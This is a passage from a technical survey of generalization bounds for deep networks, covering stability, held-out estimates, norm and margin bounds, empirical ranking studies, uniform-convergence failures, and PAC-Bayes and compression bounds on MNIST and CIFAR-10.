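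One can also leave out a single example at a time, train on the others, test on the omitted example and average the n results. Let σ be the probability that a new example is classified correctly by one of two classifiers but not by the other, where one was trained on n examples and the other on n − 1. Feldman and colleagues restate a classical result in the form

mean squared error of the leave-one-out estimate ≤ 1/(2n) + 3σ.

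With 50,000 examples and σ = 0.0001, the typical error of the estimate is at most about 1.8 percentage points. But the method requires training the network 50,000 times, and it can fail badly if σ is large. For example, a learner might answer "cat" to everything if it has an even number of training examples and "no cat" if the number is odd. Removing one example reverses all its answers, so if every label is "no cat", the leave-one-out estimate is 0 when the error is 1, and 1 when the error is 0. Yet anyone who knows the rule knows the error exactly on these distributions, so stability is sufficient for a tight estimate but not necessary.

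Older stability bounds ask for something stronger. They limit the generalization gap with uniform stability. If replacing one training example can change the loss on any input by at most u, *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a bound of the form

gap ≤ c₁·u·ln(n)·ln(1/δ) + c₂·√( ln(1/δ)/n )

for losses between 0 and 1, where c₁ and c₂ are constants. An earlier bound multiplied u by about √n and was vacuous once u reached 1/√n. Feldman and Vondrak (2019) replaced this factor with logarithms.

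However, when the loss counts errors, no such bound can help with an interpolating learner that can fit either label on a training image. Reversing that image's label reverses the learner's answer on it, so u = 1. Other losses can avoid this, but *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) objects that stability analyses need global limits on how quickly the loss can change, and these are unavailable for the nonconvex losses of neural networks. Loss stability is a weaker requirement because it concerns only the overall error. It also allows an estimate far from the training error, which matters for networks with zero training error and a generalization gap that, according to Feldman and colleagues, often exceeds 20 percentage points.

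### Learners that memorize exceptions

Knowing an algorithm's structure can also help when stability is in doubt. Feldman and colleagues study learners that combine a base classifier with a memory of the training labels. Such a learner has zero training error, and it misclassifies a test image only if the image was not in the training set and the base classifier gets it wrong. To estimate the learner's error, they count the training examples that occur exactly once in the sample and are misclassified by the base classifier, then divide by the sample size n.

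The simplest base classifier answers "cat" for every image. In 30,000 independent draws from the pool of 60,000 images, about 18,200 images occur exactly once. If the labels are coin flips, about 9,100 of these are labelled "no cat", and the estimate is 9,100/30,000, or 30.3%. The learner's population error is also 30.3%, because about 60.7% of the images are unseen and half of those are labelled "no cat". If only one image in ten is labelled "no cat", both the estimate and the error are about 6.1%. The same formula is accurate for an easy labelling and a random one, although the training error is 0 in both cases.

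The images that occur once are informative because each would have been unseen if that one draw had gone differently. The idea comes from a method for estimating the probability that the next observation belongs to a species not seen before. When the base classifier is learned from the data, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most of the order d·ln(n/d)/n, where d is now the VC dimension of the base classifier's class. This bound holds for every distribution and every labelling, but it requires a base class that is small compared with the sample. A network that stores its exceptions in the same weights as its general rules has no separate base classifier to examine.

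### Conditional variance

Gastpar and colleagues end the 2025 paper with a characterization, in terms of the conditional variance of the algorithm's error, that covers both the failures and the successes. It is easiest to see for the mean squared error. Draw a distribution D at random from the collection, then a sample S from D, and let L be the algorithm's population error. Many different distributions could have produced S, so L is still uncertain when S is known. The best estimate is the average of L over these distributions, weighted by how likely each one is given S. Its mean squared error is

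v = E[ Var(L | S) ],

and no other estimator does better.

If v is small, this estimate is usually accurate. By Chebyshev's inequality, it is off by t or more with probability at most v/t², so with v = 0.0001 it is within 5 percentage points at least 96% of the time. Conversely, if some estimator is within ε of L with probability 1 − δ, then v is at most ε² + δ, because errors lie between 0 and 1. So estimates can be accurate on average exactly when v is small. For the learner with eleven labels, L is equally likely to be 0 or 10/11 on about 90% of samples, so v is at least 0.9 × (5/11)², or about 0.19.

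This criterion is exact but hard to use, because calculating v requires a list of the possible distributions and their probabilities, and nobody has such a list for photographs. Gastpar and colleagues still list as an open question whether any single quantity is both necessary and sufficient for a tight bound.

### Why a held-out test set works

A held-out test set gives an accurate estimate for every distribution. This does not contradict Theorem 3 if the test examples are collected separately, because the theorem is about estimators E(A, S), which do not take those examples as input.

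If the test examples come from S itself, the algorithm ignores k of the examples in its sample. Its description identifies them, so E can use them as a test set. Such an algorithm is estimable for every distribution and therefore, by Theorem 3, cannot learn an easy family whose samples overlap too much with those of a hard one. In the example of linear functions with eleven labels, a learner that ignores even one of its n examples has at most n − 1 equations for n unknowns. At least eleven preferred functions then fit, so on the easy family the learner picks the true one at most one time in eleven on average.

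But if n − k examples are enough to learn the easy family, the other k show which family a sample comes from. For the linear functions, a hard sample looks like an easy one only if a preferred function also fits all k spare labels. The probability of this is at most 1/q^k, where q is the number of possible labels. With eleven labels and three spare examples, it is at most 1 in 1,331.

A similar calculation applies to any learner. Suppose that, after training on n − k examples, its error is below 2% on the easy distributions and at least 30% on the hard ones. With k = 200, we can test the classifier on the spare examples and call the sample easy if it gets fewer than 16% of them wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, this test is wrong with probability below 0.0004 for either family, apart from the rare samples on which the learner fails on an easy distribution or succeeds on a hard one. The formula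 for η already subtracts those samples. The remaining overlap is below 0.0008, so the lower bound that Theorem 3 gives on the failure probability is at most 0.0004, which is too small to matter in practice.

Real image sets seem to contain many spare examples. In Blier and Ollivier's compression experiment, networks trained on earlier MNIST labels predicted later ones well. A hard labelling that could be mistaken for the true one would have to agree with such a network on the spare images and disagree with it on many others. If a labelling disagrees with the network on 10% of all images, the chance that the two agree on all of 100 random spare images is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

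Half of a small image set can be enough to guarantee a low error if the learner leaves some of that half out of training. With 30,000 labelled draws from the pool, one can train on 25,000 and test on the other 5,000, which gives the error to within 1.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. This works for every labelling of the pool, although on random labels the test will show a high error. The guarantee covers the classifier trained on 25,000 examples. For one trained on all 30,000, we also have to assume that the extra examples do not change the error much, an assumption called loss stability.

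Gastpar and colleagues observe that if one learner is accurate on every distribution in a collection, a tight bound exists for every other algorithm on that collection. When the images are equally likely, for example, we can train the accurate learner on the same sample and compute the fraction of images on which it disagrees with the classifier in question. This fraction differs from the classifier's true error by at most the accurate learner's own error. For images, the difficulty is justifying in advance that the learner is accurate on every distribution we regard as possible.

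Practitioners who only want to know a network's error can use held-out data and need no other bound. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) presents numerically tight guarantees based on validation data. Gastpar and colleagues accept that such a bound is always available, but call it a "post hoc measurement". A test set works in the same way for a neural network, a lookup table or a coin toss. It would show that a network trained on real labels has a lower error than one trained on random labels, but not why. Gastpar and colleagues contrast this kind of bound with the VC bound, which gives a prediction before anyone trains a classifier.

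The contrast is less sharp when researchers make many such measurements. They can compare held-out errors across different labellings, architectures and sample sizes to rule out wrong explanations, as they did in the random-label experiments. But someone still has to propose an explanation, and a generalization bound for a specific algorithm is one way to state it precisely enough to test.

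## How loose are published bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and why?

Almost all the bounds published by 2019 were vacuous for the image classifiers then in use, according to *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019). Researchers have therefore mostly tested whether a bound rises and falls with the test error, which is less demanding. Bounds based on the sizes of the weights often fail this test too. The impossibility theorems account for some of the looseness, but much of it comes from the methods used to prove the bounds.

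### How norm and margin bounds work

A linear classifier computes a score w·x and answers with its sign. Its margin on an example with label y (+1 or −1) is y·(w·x), which is positive if the answer is right. Suppose that the weight vector w has length L and that no input is longer than B. For any γ > 0, a standard bound based on Rademacher complexity is

population error ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin below γ) + 2LB/(γ√n),

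plus a small term for the confidence level and for choosing L and γ after training. The number of weights does not appear. Moving an input by a distance r changes its score by at most L·r, so a margin that is large relative to L means that the training examples lie far from the boundary.

The toy dataset of Chatterjee and Zielinski shows how such a bound depends on the labels. We can extend it from four examples to n, giving each example one feature of its own and one shared feature that always agrees with the label. Every input then has length √2. The shortest w that gives every example a margin of 1 puts nearly all its weight on the shared feature, and L is just under 1. If we flip half of the labels, the shared feature becomes useless and each example needs a weight of +1 or −1 on its own feature, which makes L equal to √n. With γ = 1, the second term of the bound is about 2√2/√n for the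 original labels and 2√2 for the flipped ones. For 10,000 examples, these are 0.028 and 2.8.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) warns against treating a small norm as the cause of low error. A support vector machine picks the shortest weight vector w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, so its length L is small when the classes are well separated. Doubling w after training would not change the machine's predictions, but it would double any bound that uses L alone.

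A deep network multiplies its input by one weight matrix per layer, so the product of the layers' spectral norms limits how far the whole network can stretch an input. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, write one well-known bound of this kind in roughly the following form, without constants and logarithms:

population error ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin below γ) + B · depth · √width · (s₁·s₂·s₃·…) · M / (γ√n).

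Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the spectral norms, and M measures how far the weights moved during training, relative to those norms. With several classes, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

The product of these factors can quickly become large. For a network with five layers of width 1,024, trained to a margin of 10 on 60,000 images of length 10, the second term is about 47 if each layer has a spectral norm of 2 and M is √5. That is an error rate of 4,700%. Bringing the term below 1 would take about 130 million images, even if the norms stayed the same. Multiplying the layers' spectral norms assumes that every layer in turn stretches some input as far as possible, but actual images may be stretched much less.

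### A perfect classifier with tiny margins

A margin bound can be loose even for a linear classifier that makes no errors. Gastpar and colleagues give a half-space example in which the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the learner returns the true boundary. On a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, about two-thirds of the inputs are within 0.032 of this boundary.

If γ is the smallest margin among 1,000 training examples, typically about 0.00004, the second term of the linear bound is about 1,600. A larger γ reduces that term but increases the first, because more training examples have margins below γ. At γ = 0.032, the first term is 0.68 and the second is 2. No γ brings their sum below 1 with 1,000 examples, and even with 100,000 the best γ gives about 0.78.

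The impossibility theorems describe this kind of looseness. A flat boundary through the centre can fit any labels on 1,000 typical points in 1,000 dimensions, so a learner without the correct boundary built in could fit the training set and still often be wrong on new points.

### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang and colleagues ran the first large comparison of measures on image classifiers. They chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Repeated runs and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), brought the total to more than 10,000. They stopped training each network at the same low training loss, so that how well a network fitted the data would not indicate how well it generalized.

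They then computed more than 40 measures for each network and compared each measure's ranking of the networks with the ranking by generalization gap. Kendall's τ summarizes the agreement. It is 1 if a measure orders every pair of networks correctly, −1 if it orders every pair wrongly and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The table also gives the average τ when only one setting changes at a time, and the τ for changes in depth alone.

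| Measure | All pairs | One setting changed (average) | Depth changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.91 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
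| True gap plus random noise of about 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from the input to the output, then adds up the products. The last row is for comparison, since computing it requires knowing the true generalization gap. The scaled sharpness measure matched that row when only one setting changed.

The spectral-norm bound ordered only about 23% of pairs correctly, which is worse than random ordering. It failed on depth because deeper networks in this collection generalized better, while each additional layer adds a factor to the product of spectral norms. It also failed on dropout, because more dropout usually reduced the generalization gap while the norms grew.

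The positive results also call for some caution. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that ranked networks by depth alone, with ties broken at random, would have a τ of 0.36 over all pairs, nearly as high as the path norm's. Its average τ when only one setting changes would be just 0.11, which is why they preferred the average as a criterion.

This study tested how well measures rank networks, and many of those measures were bounds without their constants, so it did not directly measure tightness. Ranking is still related to tightness, because a bound that was always between 0 and 5 points above the true error would correctly order any two networks whose errors differ by more than 5 points. Multiplying a complexity term by a constant does not change the order, so better constants alone could not fix a bound that ranks networks backwards.

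### Failures hidden by averages

Dziugaite and colleagues argued against judging a measure by its average performance, because a theory meant to explain the effect of depth should not get some changes in depth consistently wrong and make up for it elsewhere. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and compared pairs of configurations that differed in one respect: learning rate, width, depth, training-set size or dataset. They ran each configuration ten times, which gave 100 comparisons per pair, and discarded comparisons in which the two generalization gaps differed by less than the measurement noise.

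In total they made 1.6 million comparisons with 24 measures. Every measure predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one pair of configurations. This test is severe because a single bad pair is enough to fail it, but the noise filter makes it unlikely that these failures were accidents. The filter also removed most of the evidence on width. Only 328 of 4,000 pairs that differed in width remained, because making these networks wider hardly changed their error.

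Some measures did well within a narrower range. Most correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, norm-based measures did best on changes in learning rate, and a few PAC-Bayes measures correctly predicted the effects of many changes in depth. However, for changes in depth on CIFAR-10, no measure was much better than a coin flip on average, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several that worked well. The two collections of networks differed in several ways, including that most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout and none of Dziugaite and colleagues' did. A measure's success at ranking networks in one collection is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed in another.

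### Bounds that grow with more data

More training data usually reduces test error, so a bound that explains generalization should fall too. Nagarajan and Kolter checked this on MNIST with fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024. They updated the weights after every example and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

As the number of training examples n grew, the test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), while the two spectral-norm bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the error would fall to less than a third of its previous value, while the bounds would become more than six times as large. The formula for the bounds divides by √n, but the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, which more than cancelled the division. The distance between the trained weights and their starting values also grew,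 at least as fast as n^0.4.

Nagarajan and Kolter trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on different samples, and found that the distance between the two sets of trained weights also grew with sample size. No single reference point can therefore stay close to both sets, which limits how much such a bound can be improved by measuring distance from a point other than the starting weights.

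The bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of examples, so the growth comes partly from this training method. Dziugaite and colleagues likewise found that most measures fell as the training set grew. The exceptions included some norm-based bounds, mostly on shallow and narrow networks.

### Small changes to training

These comparisons are now six or seven years old. In a position paper first posted in October 2025, Zhang and Louis examined how far a measure moves when a change in training leaves the test error nearly the same. Their main example is the path norm of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, trained on FashionMNIST (small grey-scale pictures of clothing). They varied the training set from 100 to 50,000 images and changed only the optimizer or its learning rate:

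| Optimizer and learning rate | Path norm on small training sets | Change as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | about 100,000 | steady decrease |
| Adam, 0.01 | about 0.1 | irregular rises and falls |
| Adam, 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | decrease by a factor of about 10,000 |

SGD is stochastic gradient descent, and Adam is a variant that adapts the step size for each weight. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove these differences. The errors in the first and second rows were similar, but the path norms differed by a factor of about a million, so a bound proportional to the path norm cannot be close to the true error in both rows.

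The path norm also kept changing after a network had fitted every training label, rising under Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 and slowly declining under SGD. Zhang and Louis suggest that the optimizer keeps scaling up the network's scores without changing many of its predictions. For networks with normalization layers, which cancel the overall scale of the weights, they proved that one can choose the learning rates so that the weights keep growing while the network computes exactly the same function at every step. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights then grows too.

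A PAC-Bayes measure that compares the trained weights with zero was much less sensitive to the optimizer. However, its values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 were nearly identical, although the test errors differed clearly and fell at different rates as the training sets grew. A PAC-Bayes bound based on functions instead of weights ranked two-class versions of the three datasets correctly, but by construction its value cannot depend on the optimizer.

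Stability is not enough to make a measure useful. Parameter counts were perfectly stable in these tests, but only because training does not change them. Zhang and Louis agree with the objection that a good measure should respond to the choice of optimizer, since optimizers influence which classifier a network learns, but they argue that the measure should change about as much as the predictions do. Their results are a reasonable argument against the path norm as a general explanation, though a version restricted to one fixed training procedure might still be informative.

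### A failure on a known distribution

These measurements don't explain why the bounds are loose. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an example in which uniform convergence gives a vacuous bound even though the data and the algorithm are known exactly, so missing information about them is not the only possible cause.

Each input has two parts. The first is a signal, 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second is noise, D independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance 32/D. A linear classifier starts with its weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds y·x to the weights for each of the n training examples. The signal weights become 2nu, and the noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

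The classifier is right when the score multiplied by the label is positive. The signal adds 2n · 2 · (1/n) = 4 to this product on every example. On a new example, the noise adds a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 32·√(n/D). If D = 1,024n, the standard deviation is 1, and the classifier errs only when the noise is below −4, which happens on about 3 in 100,000 new examples.

The noise contributes much more on a training example, because the example's own noise vector is part of the weights. The dot product of that vector with itself is its squared length, about 32. If we reverse the noise in a training example and keep its signal and label, this contribution becomes about −32.

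| Example | Signal | Noise | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | 0 ± 1 | 4 ± 1 | almost always right |
| Training | 4 | 32 ± 1 | 36 ± 1 | right |
| Training, with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 ± 1 | −28 ± 1 | wrong |

The classifier is therefore wrong on every example of the reversed training set. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so this set is just as likely to occur as the original.

The smallest useful class for uniform convergence contains only the classifiers that this algorithm learns from typical samples of this distribution. The guarantee must hold for all of them at once on all but a fraction δ of samples. The excluded samples must be the same for every classifier, even though each classifier has its own reversed set. If δ is at most 1/4, the guarantee covers both a random sample and its reversed version with probability at least 1/2. So for some sample S, the class contains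 the classifier learned from S and the guarantee covers the reversed version of S. This classifier's population error is close to 0 but its error on the reversed set is 1, so the guarantee's margin must be close to 1.

The norm bound for linear classifiers does no better. In this example the weights have length 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the training margin is about 36, so the second term is about 1.9 for every n.

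The true error in the table is calculated directly, so not knowing the distribution cannot be why the bound is loose here. The impossibility theorem of Gastpar and colleagues does not apply either, because only one distribution is allowed for each sample size, which makes the constant estimate "3 in 100,000" accurate. The bound is loose because it requires training and population error to be close for all the learned classifiers on all typical samples, and this requirement is not met.

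Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained neural network. They placed two classes on concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on about 4,000 to 65,000 points. The test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, which again gives a set as likely as the original. The network misclassified all of these points, even with about 60,000 of them. Its boundary ran between the spheres in most places but bulged around each training point far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere.

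They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple overall but have many small irregularities near the training data. These irregularities hardly affect predictions on new examples but prevent uniform convergence. The experiment supports this for one artificial dataset. Nobody can build a reversed set of photographs this way, because no simple operation is known to turn one sample of photographs into another that is equally likely.

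### The dispute over one-sided bounds

In this example, the classifier has high error on the reversed set but low error on new data. A guarantee of low error only has to rule out the opposite case, in which a classifier does well on its training set but poorly on new data. Bartlett and Long (2021) therefore object, in *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm Interpolation*, that the construction shows only that uniform convergence cannot prove that a classifier is poor.

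Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their proof does not cover one-sided bounds. But they argue that existing techniques control the difference in both directions, and that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated in one direction, are nearly vacuous in their example.

A one-sided bound over the class in their example would be tiny, because every classifier in it has a population error close to 0. But we know this only because we calculated the errors first. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) points out that, in general, one-sided uniform convergence always follows once we have proved that a learner succeeds, so it matters which is proved first. It proposes considering only classifiers with zero training error. For these, the one-sided and two-sided versions are the same, because population error cannot be lower than zero.

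This restriction has worked in some simple models. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) used it to explain why linear regression on Gaussian data can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well. *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (2021) found that, for a linear model on randomly chosen features, the classical bound became vacuous while the bound over interpolating predictors stayed within a constant factor of the true error.

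*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) suggests another remedy, which is to apply uniform convergence to a simpler substitute for the learned classifier. In the example with signal and noise, one could set all the noise weights to zero. This leaves only a few weights, so the substitute's training error is a good estimate of its population error. One then has to use knowledge of the noise to show separately that the noise weights add little error on new examples. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this substitute, but objected that a bound for it does not fully explain why the original classifier works.

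### Least-norm interpolation

Bartlett and Long proved a negative result that does not depend on uniform convergence. They studied linear regression with real-valued labels and many more coordinates than examples, where many weight vectors fit the training data exactly and the learner returns the shortest one. If the inputs vary strongly in one direction and very slightly in a huge number of others, this learner can fit noisy labels exactly while its excess error (its squared error minus that of the best possible predictor) shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

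One theorem covers any bound that depends only on the learned predictor, the sample size and the confidence level, provided the bound holds for a broad set of distributions and grows by at most a constant factor when the sample size doubles. For most sample sizes, any such bound stays above a fixed positive constant at least half of the time on some well-behaved distributions, even though the predictor's excess error goes to zero as the sample grows.

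The proof compares two situations. In the first, the inputs come from a continuous distribution, so a new input never coincides with a training input. In the second, they come from a finite pool of 2n inputs, and about 1.39n random draws contain n different inputs on average. For example, about 41,600 draws from a pool of 60,000 contain 30,000 different inputs on average. When an input is drawn more than once, the learner in effect fits the average of its labels. Bartlett and Long adjust the label noise in the first situation to match this averaging, so that the learned predictors have the same distribution in both.

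In the pool, about 35% of the inputs come up exactly once. On these, the predictor reproduces one noisy label, so its expected squared error on another noisy label for the same input is twice the noise variance, while the best predictor's is equal to the noise variance. The excess error over the whole pool is therefore at least about 35% of the noise variance on average. A bound valid for the pool has to allow for this excess, and it is applied to the same predictors in the continuous case, where the excess error is close to zero. The condition on doubling the sample is needed because the two cases use different numbers of examples, 1.39n and n.

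Bartlett and Long state that this theorem applies however the bound was proved, although Gastpar and colleagues describe it as limited to uniform convergence. Its main restriction is on the information the bound may use. With the whole training set, one could tell the two situations apart by checking for repeated inputs.

### Which causes account for which findings

Bounds are loose in the half-space example and the least-norm theorem for the same reason as in the impossibility theorems. Each bound is computed from information that is the same in an easy case and a hard one, so it has to be large in both.

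The need to cover hard cases cannot explain a bound of 4,700%, because an error rate never exceeds 100%. The excess comes from the proof, for instance from multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch its input. That need also cannot explain why bounds on MNIST grew with the training set, since the limit on accuracy in Theorem 2 of Gastpar and colleagues falls as the training set grows.

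Sensitivity to the scale of the weights is also avoidable. Norm bounds usually hold for all settings of the weights at once, so if several settings give the same classifier, the lowest of their bounds is valid for it. Similarly, the information needed to distinguish MNIST from CIFAR-10 was available to the PAC-Bayes measure that failed to do so, since another bound separated the two datasets using only the architecture and the training data.

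The ranking errors are harder to explain. Theorem 2 averages over all labellings, so it is unsurprising that a bound fails somewhere, but the theorem does not predict that the spectral-norm bound will fail on deeper networks trained on the real labels of CIFAR-10.

We can test whether a bound is loose because it has to hold for every distribution by comparing it, on the same data, with a tighter bound that also holds for every distribution. On MNIST, some PAC-Bayes bounds are well below the error of random guessing without assuming anything about the distribution. The need to cover every distribution therefore doesn't explain why the spectral-norm bounds on MNIST are so much larger.

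## How can a bound hold for every distribution and still be small on real images?

A bound can hold for every distribution and still be small for some classifiers, as long as it is large for nearly all the others. The earlier bound built around a single classifier h₀ is the extreme case, because it can be small only for h₀. Most non-vacuous bounds for image networks can be small for many classifiers, usually simple ones or ones that training is likely to reach. The tightest also use images that were not used to train the network.

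### Unequal shares of the failure probability

A guarantee with δ = 0.05 may fail on 5% of training sets. The usual union bound divides this allowance equally among all classifiers, but the proof does not require equal shares. Suppose that, before seeing any data, we give each classifier h a share p(h), and that the shares add up to at most 1. A classifier with population error above ε gets all n training examples right with probability at most exp(−εn), as in Zhao's argument for finite classes. Setting this probability equal to p(h)·δ gives each classifier its own limit:

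ε(h) = ( ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

The failure probabilities then add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h that fits the training set perfectly has population error at most ε(h).

One way to choose the shares is to describe each classifier by a string of bits, so that no description is the beginning of another. If a fair coin generates bits one at a time, a description of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). At most one description can come up, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 and can serve as shares. For a classifier with zero training error, the result is

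population error ≤ ( ℓ·ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

The table applies this formula to 30,000 examples from the pool of 60,000 images with two possible labels, at 95% confidence.

| Length of description | Bound on population error | Share of all labellings with a description this short |
|---|---|---|
| 300 bits | 0.7% | at most 1 in 2^59,700 |
| 3,000 bits | 6.9% | at most 1 in 2^57,000 |
| 10,000 bits | 23.1% | at most 1 in 2^50,000 |
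| 21,600 bits | 49.9% | at most 1 in 2^38,400 |
| 60,000 bits (a plain list of labels) | 139% | all |

If the classifier makes some training errors, Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar bound, equal to the training error plus √((ℓ·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/2n). For 3,000 bits, the square-root term is 18.6 percentage points.

We have to fix the code before seeing the data. Otherwise we could design a code that describes the learned classifier in one bit, and the bound would be meaningless.

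### Why this agrees with the impossibility theorem

By the earlier argument from Theorem 1, any valid bound on this pool must exceed 25% in at least about 95% of draws of a labelling and a training set. The description-length bound easily meets this requirement, because it is below 25% only for descriptions shorter than about 10,800 bits, and fewer than one labelling in 2^49,000 has a description that short.

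The bound can be small even though the same training set and classifier can also occur when the classifier is often wrong. Suppose a classifier with a 3,000-bit description fits all 30,000 training examples. Many other labellings of the pool also match those examples, and under most of them the classifier is wrong on about 30% of the pool. But under any one of those labellings, the chance of drawing a training set that the classifier fits perfectly is about 0.7^30,000, or less than 1 in 10^4,600. The bound is wrong in these cases, but they are so rare that they fall well within the 5% of draws on which it is allowed to fail.

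The bound limits how often it fails for each true labelling, but it doesn't determine which labellings are probable after a given training set. It is therefore consistent with the bound that someone who considered all 2^60,000 labellings equally likely beforehand would still expect the classifier to err on about 30% of the pool after seeing it fit the training set.

### From one classifier to a distribution

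Describing a network with a million weights exactly takes millions of bits, far too many for a useful bound. But many weights can change slightly without affecting the predictions, so much of the detail in an exact description is unnecessary. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the need for an exact description by replacing the single classifier with a distribution over classifiers.

The *prior* P is a distribution over classifiers chosen before seeing the data. The learned distribution Q can depend on the data in any way. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far Q is from P:

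KL(Q‖P) = average over h drawn from Q of ln( Q(h)/P(h) ).

In the form given by Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average population error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ),

where both averages are over classifiers drawn from Q. If Q puts all its probability on one classifier, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and we are back to shares of the failure probability. If P is uniform over a million classifiers and Q is uniform over 1,000 of them, the divergence is ln(1,000), or 6.9. Picking out a single classifier would cost 13.8.

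The proof has three steps:

1. For a classifier fixed in advance, let a be its training error and b its population error, and let kl(a‖b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). The expected value of exp(n·kl(a‖b)) over training sets is at most 2√n.
2. P does not depend on the data, so the same limit holds when we also average over classifiers drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, this average is at most 2√n/δ on all but a fraction δ of training sets.
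3. For any function φ, its average under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(φ) under P. Taking φ = n·kl(a‖b) shows that the average of kl(a‖b) under Q is at most (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

The square-root formula follows because kl(a‖b) is at least 2(b − a)². Keeping kl itself gives a tighter bound when training error is low. For example, if the right-hand side in step 3 is 0.01 and the average training error is zero, the square-root formula gives 7.1%, while solving for b directly gives 1.0%. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) derives explicit formulas that come close to the direct solution and a way to minimize the bound during training.

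For a neural network, P and Q usually assign each weight a bell curve. Suppose every weight has mean 0 under both, and standard deviation 1 under P. A weight that must be set precisely, with a standard deviation of 0.1 under Q, adds 1.8 to the divergence, while one that can have a standard deviation of 0.9 adds only 0.01. With 100,000 weights and 60,000 examples, the margin is about 123 percentage points in the first case and 9 in the second. A PAC-Bayes bound can therefore be small for a very large network, but only if most of its weights need little precision.

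### The first non-vacuous bounds

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bound for a network with many more weights than training examples. They gave each weight of a fully connected MNIST network a bell curve instead of a single value, then adjusted the curves to minimize the PAC-Bayes bound. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the bound as about 17% and the test error as about 2.5%. The guarantee covers a network whose weights are drawn at random from the adjusted curves (Q), not the network that ordinary training produced.

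Without such careful adjustment, PAC-Bayes bounds grow with the size of the network. In *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026), an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound was 148% for a network with about 102,000 weights and 947% for one with 4.2 million, even though the larger network had the lower test error (0.8% compared with 2.6%). The bound grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights, as the formula predicts if every weight adds the same amount to the divergence.

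Compression bounds also use description length, but they shorten the description first. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used existing algorithms that remove some weights and round the rest. It also used the network's tolerance for small changes to the remaining weights. Together, these gave the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet. On MNIST, according to Göring and colleagues, the same method gave an error bound of about 46% for a small convolutional network with a test error of about 1%.

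In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues restricted training to a few directions in weight space, as Goldblum and colleagues did in their test of the CIFAR-10 labels, and obtained error bounds of 11.6% on MNIST and 58.2% on CIFAR-10. By the zero-error formula, a bound of 11.6% with 60,000 examples allows a description of roughly 10,000 bits. The CIFAR-10 bound is well below the 90% error of random guessing, although García-Pérez and colleagues describe their 2025 results as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on that dataset.

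A compression bound applies to the compressed network. Than and Phan (2025) point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* that a tight bound on an altered network may not mean much for the original, because the two may behave differently.

### Priors fitted on part of the data

A prior centred on random starting weights is usually far from any good classifier. One remedy is to train a network on part of the training set, centre the prior on the trained weights, and compute the bound on the remaining examples. The prior is then independent of those examples, as the proof requires. In 2021, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used this method to get an error bound of about 2.3% on MNIST for a network with randomly drawn weights and a test error of about 1.4%.

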